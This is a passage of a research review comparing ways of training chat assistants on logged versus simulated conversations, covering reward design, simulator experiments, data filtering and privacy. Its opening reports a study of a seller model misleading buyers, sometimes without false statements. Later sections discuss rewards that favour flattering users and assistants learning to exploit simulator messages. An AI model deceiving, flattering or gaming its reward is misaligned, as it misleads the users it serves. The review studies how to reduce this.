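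belief misalignment = (distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) ÷ number of seller messages

where the distance is the sum of the buyer's errors over the facts. If the errors rise from 2.5 to 3.5 over four messages, the misalignment is 0.25. The paper rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. This measure can catch a seller who misleads without stating anything false. Across 60 dialogues from four tasks, it had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of deceptiveness, higher than the four alternatives (0.58 to 0.74).

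| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained with multi-turn PPO | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO cut misalignment by about 78% compared with the ordinary Instruct model. The task reward fell by about a quarter, although Abdulhai and colleagues write that there was no significant sacrifice in performance. Imitating filtered dialogues achieved nearly two thirds of that reduction in misalignment with almost no loss of task reward. The study didn't include a version rewarded one reply at a time, so it doesn't establish that the training had to cover whole conversations. People rated dialogues to validate the measure, but none of them talked to the trained seller.

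### What the reward can take into account

Training on either logged or simulated conversations can reward an assistant for pleasing the user. The approval recorded in logs comes from people who have read a reply but usually haven't yet acted on it, and most written follow-ups also come before the user has acted. A simulated user can be just as easy to please, like the one in the Fudan experiment that accepted wrong answers. The methods differ in which consequences of a reply can appear before the reward.

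Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter that omits a required qualification and asks if it is ready to send. The assistant replies "It's excellent", and the user gives a thumbs-up within seconds. Three weeks later, the employer rejects the application. The log records the rejection only if the user returns to the same conversation and mentions it, and even then it shows only what followed from the old model's praise. A judge given the job requirements could mark down the praise immediately.

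If developers simulate the employer as well as the user, a simulated rollout can include the rejection before anyone scores the reply. Most of the simulators in these experiments play only the user. In such a rollout, the user thanks the assistant, the conversation ends, and the praise is rewarded as it would have been if a real user gave a thumbs-up.

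## What the experiments share and where they differ

The training experiments differ in what the reward covers and in several other ways. The table compares the main ones.

| Experiment | Earlier assistant replies | Later user messages | What the reward covers | Assistant size (billion parameters) | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHI (Meta) | Untrained Llama | Logged follow-up, as a hint | One reply | 8 | Judge models, 10 people |
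| Self-distillation (ETH Zurich) | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | Logged follow-up, as a hint | One reply | 4–8 | Judge models, programs |
| CollabLLM | GPT-4o, then policy | Prompted simulator | A reply and up to two more exchanges | 8 | Judge models, programs, 201 people |
| REFUEL | Policy | Prompted simulator | Whole conversation | 8 | Judge model |
| IterPO (Meta) | Latest policy | A copy of the starting model | Rest of the conversation | 7 | Program |
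| Fudan, stored | Untrained Gemma | None | Not specified | 4 | Judge model, program |
| Fudan, rollouts | Policy | Prompted or fine-tuned simulator | Final result | 4 | Judge model, program |
| Berkeley, logs | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | None | One reply | 3 | Judge models |
| Berkeley, rollouts | Policy | Prompted or fine-tuned simulator | Whole conversation | 1.5 and 3 | Judge models, 283 people |
| Google, rollouts | Policy | Prompted or fine-tuned simulator | Average over replies | 1.5 | Judge model |

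People judged assistants in only three of the ten rows, and they never compared a log-trained assistant with a simulator-trained one. No assistant in the table has more than 8 billion parameters. Commercial chatbots are much larger and may already have some of the habits this training teaches.

### Comparisons that change one thing

Several of these projects include a comparison that changes only one factor. Suh and colleagues trained two assistants with the same real opening messages, judges and reward, and changed only the simulator that wrote the later messages. The assistant trained with the prompted simulator satisfied 56.6% of WildBench's checklist items, compared with 61.5% for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. That gap must come from the simulator or from luck in training. CollabLLM and IterPO each have a comparison that changes only how much of the later conversation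 the reward covers, and RLHI has one that changes only whether the rewriting model is given the user's complaint.

Every comparison between logs and rollouts, at both Berkeley and Fudan, changed several things at once, so a developer can learn from the results which overall method did better, but not which part of it to keep. The two October 2026 studies, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* from Google and the MIMESIS paper by Phan and colleagues, compare simulators with one another and don't add a new test against logs.

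One combination is missing from the table: fixed, stored conversations with a reward for the whole conversation. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, tried it on question answering. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model held three-step conversations with a teacher, which was a script or a mixture of a script and the same model. Each finished conversation received a reward *r*, and training then maximised

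*J* = E[*r* × Σ log π(reply | conversation so far)]

where the sum covers the assistant's replies and E averages over the stored conversations. The formula comes from a simple inequality. Let *u* be the new policy's probability of a stored conversation divided by the old policy's. The new policy's expected reward equals the average of *r* × *u* over the stored conversations. Since *u* is never less than 1 + log *u*, replacing it with 1 + log *u* gives a lower bound, as long as rewards aren't negative. *J* is the only part of that bound that depends on the new policy. Raising *J* therefore raises a guaranteed minimum, though the guarantee is tight only while the two policies are similar.

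If developers used this method on WildChat, the reward could depend on what real users wrote later, which single-turn training doesn't use. But the method only changes the probability of replies already in the log, so the new assistant would learn from GPT-3.5's better conversations without ever trying replies of its own.

### CollabLLM and Berkeley's prompted simulator

People rated CollabLLM's assistant higher than the Llama model it started from. Suh and colleagues gave their basic prompted simulator nearly the same instructions as CollabLLM's simulator, though the two projects differed in almost everything else. People liked the resulting assistant no better than the model it started from.

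| | CollabLLM | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
| Simulator | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
| What the simulator knows | A finished document (for writing) | A one-line goal |
| Training topics | Writing, code and maths | Anything in WildChat |
| Training examples by a stronger model | Yes, by GPT-4o | No |
| Reward | Task success, brevity and interactivity | Helpfulness |
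| Human study | One assistant each, rated from 1 to 10 | Two assistants side by side |
| Minimum number of exchanges | 8 | 5 |

The results may not conflict at all. CollabLLM's best-known figure is the share of people who rated their document "very good", 56.9% against 39.3%. To put this on Berkeley's scale, pick one random participant from each group, count only whether each gave that rating, and split ties evenly. CollabLLM then wins

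50 + (56.9 − 39.3) ÷ 2 = 58.8%

of the time. The groups were small, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 67%. Berkeley's interval for its prompted simulator, 46.5% to 54.9%, overlaps with it. The cut-off also matters a good deal. Wu and colleagues report that 91.4% of CollabLLM's users rated the document at least "good", compared with 88.5% for the original Llama. The same calculation with that cut-off gives 51.5%, very close to Berkeley's 50.6%.

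If the difference is real, the reward is a likely cause. CollabLLM rewarded interactivity, which encouraged questions directly, while at Berkeley questions could raise the reward only by improving the rest of the conversation. Of CollabLLM's users, 63.8% found it highly engaging, compared with 42.6% of the original Llama's users.

CollabLLM also penalised length, and its writing conversations became about a fifth shorter. Wang and colleagues at Fudan used the same writing task with a prompted simulator and no length penalty. Their conversations grew by over 60%, and the documents got worse. Their simulator and starting model also differed, so the comparison only weakly suggests that the penalty matters.

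CollabLLM's simulated user was also better able to answer questions, because Berkeley's had only a one-line goal and had to make up any other details. The two sets of instructions are nearly the same, but Berkeley's printed version lacks CollabLLM's sentence telling the user to "provide the necessary information" when asked. An assistant trained with Berkeley's simulator may therefore have had less to gain from asking questions.

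Training examples from GPT-4o may explain part of CollabLLM's success, since imitating them accounted for much of the rise in interactivity. The CollabLLM paper also includes a system prompt that describes the assistant as "highly interactive" and as always asking when a message is unclear. If CollabLLM was the only assistant given this prompt in the human study, some of its lead over the original Llama came from the instructions. The study's third assistant, a Llama prompted to ask questions, partly controls for this. CollabLLM's average ratings were only slightly higher than those of the better of the other two assistants.

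Both studies used the same three kinds of writing, so the type of task doesn't explain the difference. The simulator does seem to matter most for writing, though. On WildBench, Berkeley's fine-tuned simulator led the basic prompted one by 12.9 percentage points of checklist items in creative writing, 11.8 in role playing and 10.2 in editing, but not significantly in maths or coding. A prompted simulator can apparently still work for writing when combined with CollabLLM's reward, goal documents and GPT-4o examples.

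The length of the conversations may also matter. Wu and colleagues collected ratings every three turns. Ratings of the original Llama fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while those of CollabLLM and the prompted Llama rose over the conversation. Participants in the Berkeley study could stop after five exchanges, before such a decline would show. Still, that study did detect the benefit of the fine-tuned simulator.

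The evidence doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed, but it does show that the simulator's instructions alone don't determine how well people will like the assistant. An inexpensive next step would be to run CollabLLM's assistant through Berkeley's side-by-side test, which would separate the effects of the training and the study design.

### Whose conversations are in the logs

Filters for toxic content removed about a fifth of WildChat's first release, and removing duplicates left 826,319 conversations. Suh and colleagues kept the 474,405 in English, then dropped those with stock openings, which left 301,396 (29% of the original collection). They note that their findings may not hold in other languages.

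Other groups filtered the same release differently. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM on 343,951 conversations. The later Google study used a stricter filter for toxic content and removed openings that repeated any ten-word sequence, leaving 135,901 conversations. Two simulators "trained on WildChat" may therefore have learned from quite different sets of users.

The logs also reflect what assistants could do at the time. In 2023 and early 2024, ChatGPT could only apologize when a user asked it to turn a website into a PDF. An assistant with the right tools can now do it, and the user's next message would be about the file. Logs from other services can also look very different. The Google paper cites a 2026 study of coding agents in which users corrected or interrupted the agent 44% of the time, whereas only 14% of the WildChat reactions that Google labelled were critical. The two studies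 define such reactions differently, but an assistant trained only on WildChat probably gets too little practice with users who push back.

An average over logged conversations can also hide a change's harm to some groups of users. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* describes a health coach that could use tools. In its logs, relying heavily on tools for everyone raised the estimated average value but harmed some groups, most notably people who knew little about health but were confident in their own abilities. The pilot had only seven users and 280 rated turns, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't show how common it is.

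### Rare and risky conversations

Simulation should help most with rare situations. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves a user who describes symptoms of a stroke while asking about something else. A Berkeley training run starts from at most 19,200 logged conversations (64 at each of 300 steps), so it would include about two of these. Developers can simulate as many as they like.

Developers can also find such cases in logs and use them more often in training. Berkeley's training set of 268,636 conversations would contain about 27. Simulation becomes necessary when the logs contain no examples, or too few to cover the ways these conversations can go.

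In Berkeley's simulated conversations, all the users' goals and most of the opening messages came from WildChat, so the simulators added no new topics and varied only how the conversations continued. The fine-tuned simulator had also learned from logs that excluded toxic conversations, which are among the cases where an assistant most needs practice in refusing.

Someone therefore has to specify the missing situations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) does this to test assistants. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a user with a set persona, a hidden adversarial goal and instructions on what to probe, and adapts to the assistant's replies for up to six turns. Developers could use similar scenarios in training, but an assistant could still fail in situations nobody thought to include.

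Phan and colleagues derived 13 difficult behaviours from ThoughtTrace, a collection in which real users reported why they had sent each message and what they thought of the replies. The behaviours include judging a reply by unstated criteria, gradually changing the request, and not cooperating when asked to clarify. The researchers trained a simulator to show these behaviours in customer-support scenarios, rewarding it when the chosen behaviour came at a suitable moment, seemed natural, and fitted the facts of the case.

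Steering a simulator toward a particular situation can make its conversations less typical in other ways. *Controllable User Simulation* compared simulated conversations with real ones from WildChat.

| User | Turns per conversation | Words per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Real WildChat users | 4.31 | 113 |
| Fine-tuned simulator, no steering | 3.55 | 86 |
| Fine-tuned simulator with a persona and goal | 6.01 | 85 |
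| Prompted simulator with a persona and goal | 7.85 | 75 |
| Prompted simulator with a scenario | 8.62 | 68 |
| Prompted simulator with a scenario and a length limit | 4.45 | 92 |

In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), a prompted simulator given a scenario talked for twice as many turns as real users did. A length limit largely corrected this, but developers have to notice such a distortion before they can correct it. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to teach a simulator to cover every part of a specified task, with checks for errors that a real user wouldn't make.

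### Consent and privacy

WildChat's users gave their consent, and the release contains their internet addresses in encrypted form. But users also paste in emails and documents that mention other people, who did not consent. If a service lets users opt out of training, the logs it trains on probably contain too little confidential work, because people who do such work have the most reason to opt out.

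A prompted simulator avoids most of these problems because it needs no logs of its own, but a fine-tuned simulator learns from the same messages as a log-trained assistant and could reproduce details from them. Suh and colleagues published their simulators, which is reasonable for models trained on a public collection. A company that fine-tuned a simulator on private chats would have to protect it as carefully as the chats.

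Studies with human participants have their own privacy rules, which affect what they can test. Suh and colleagues told participants not to enter sensitive personal information. They scanned the messages automatically for names, addresses and similar details, then checked the flagged messages and a random sample of the rest by hand. They also deleted participants' Prolific IDs within 30 days of the end of data collection. Wu and colleagues asked participants for consent to publish what they wrote and urged them to stick to public topics or invented stories.

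These are sensible precautions, but both studies included personal statements, which are hard to write well without personal details. A question about the applicant's experience is less useful when the applicant shouldn't answer it fully. The studies may therefore underestimate the value of asking questions in ordinary use, although CollabLLM also required participants to engage with the assistant, which tends to raise its estimate.

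### Short simulated continuations of real conversations

Suh and colleagues propose combining the two methods by starting short rollouts from prefixes of logged conversations. Berkeley's rollouts already do this in a limited way when they begin with a real user's opening message.

The proposal addresses a history mismatch that fine-tuned simulators also have. Berkeley's simulator learned how people respond to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As the new assistant changes, its conversations become unlike any in the logs, and the simulator's messages may become unrealistic. The assistant could even learn to exploit those messages. A short continuation stays closer to the conversations the simulator was trained on.

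Researchers in other areas of reinforcement learning have studied the same trade-off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains a method called model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which starts short simulations from real situations. Let *d* be the difference between the new policy and the one that produced the data, *e* the simulator's error per turn, *k* the number of simulated turns, and γ the discount for each turn of delay. MBPO's limit on how far the simulation can overstate the policy's real performance is proportional to

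*d*γᵏ ÷ (1 − γ)² + *ke* ÷ (1 − γ)

The first term, for the history mismatch, shrinks with more simulated turns, while the second, for the simulator gap, grows. Adding a turn to a simulation of *k* turns lowers the first term by *d*γᵏ ÷ (1 − γ) and raises the second by *e* ÷ (1 − γ), so it tightens the limit only if

*d*γᵏ > *e*

When γ is 0.8 and *d* is 0.1, the best length is four turns if the simulator's error is 0.05 and two turns if it is 0.07. At an error of 0.12, even one simulated turn makes the limit worse. Like the Fudan bounds, this formula is too loose to set the length for real chat, but it shows why a better simulator justifies longer continuations.

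A short horizon is a bigger problem when a reply's benefit takes longer to appear. In the cover letter example, asking a single question improves the assistant's next reply, so one simulated answer is enough. An assistant that needs three answers before it can write a good letter would look unhelpful throughout a two-turn simulation. MBPO deals with this by training a second model to estimate the rewards that come after the simulation ends. The Q-function in Meta's IterPO could do the same for chat, though it would need data on how similar conversations ended.

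No published experiment seems to have tested the full proposal on real chats. The closest is the comparison method in REFUEL that used a simulated user to continue conversation histories from a dataset, but it simulated each conversation to the end, so it provides little evidence about short simulations.

Two other results suggest that looking a couple of turns ahead may give most of the benefit. Wu and colleagues chose to look two exchanges ahead because that gave the best balance of results and cost. In *ShopMind* (2026), a simulator of online shoppers chose each action after predicting what might follow. It matched real shoppers' logs from the Chinese site Taobao more closely as it looked further ahead, up to two steps, after which the match levelled off or got slightly worse. However, that experiment didn't train an assistant, and clicks in a shop are easier to predict than messages.

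Developers would also have to choose which prefixes to start from. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models that use tools for maths and search. A small model continued from prefixes of a larger model's stored attempts and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each token. Later prefixes fit the small model less well, because it would have made different choices by then, so the method trains more often on early ones. It matched or beat training on the small model's own attempts, and produced each attempt at least four times as fast. In chat, favouring early prefixes would also reduce the history mismatch, but would give the assistant less practice with long conversations.

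Starting from a fixed point also lets developers try several user reactions to the same reply. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) does this to test agents. It saves the complete state before each user message, then goes back and substitutes a different message without regenerating the earlier turns. In training, the user could answer the assistant's question in one continuation and ignore it in another. Developers would still need real conversations to decide how much weight to give each continuation.
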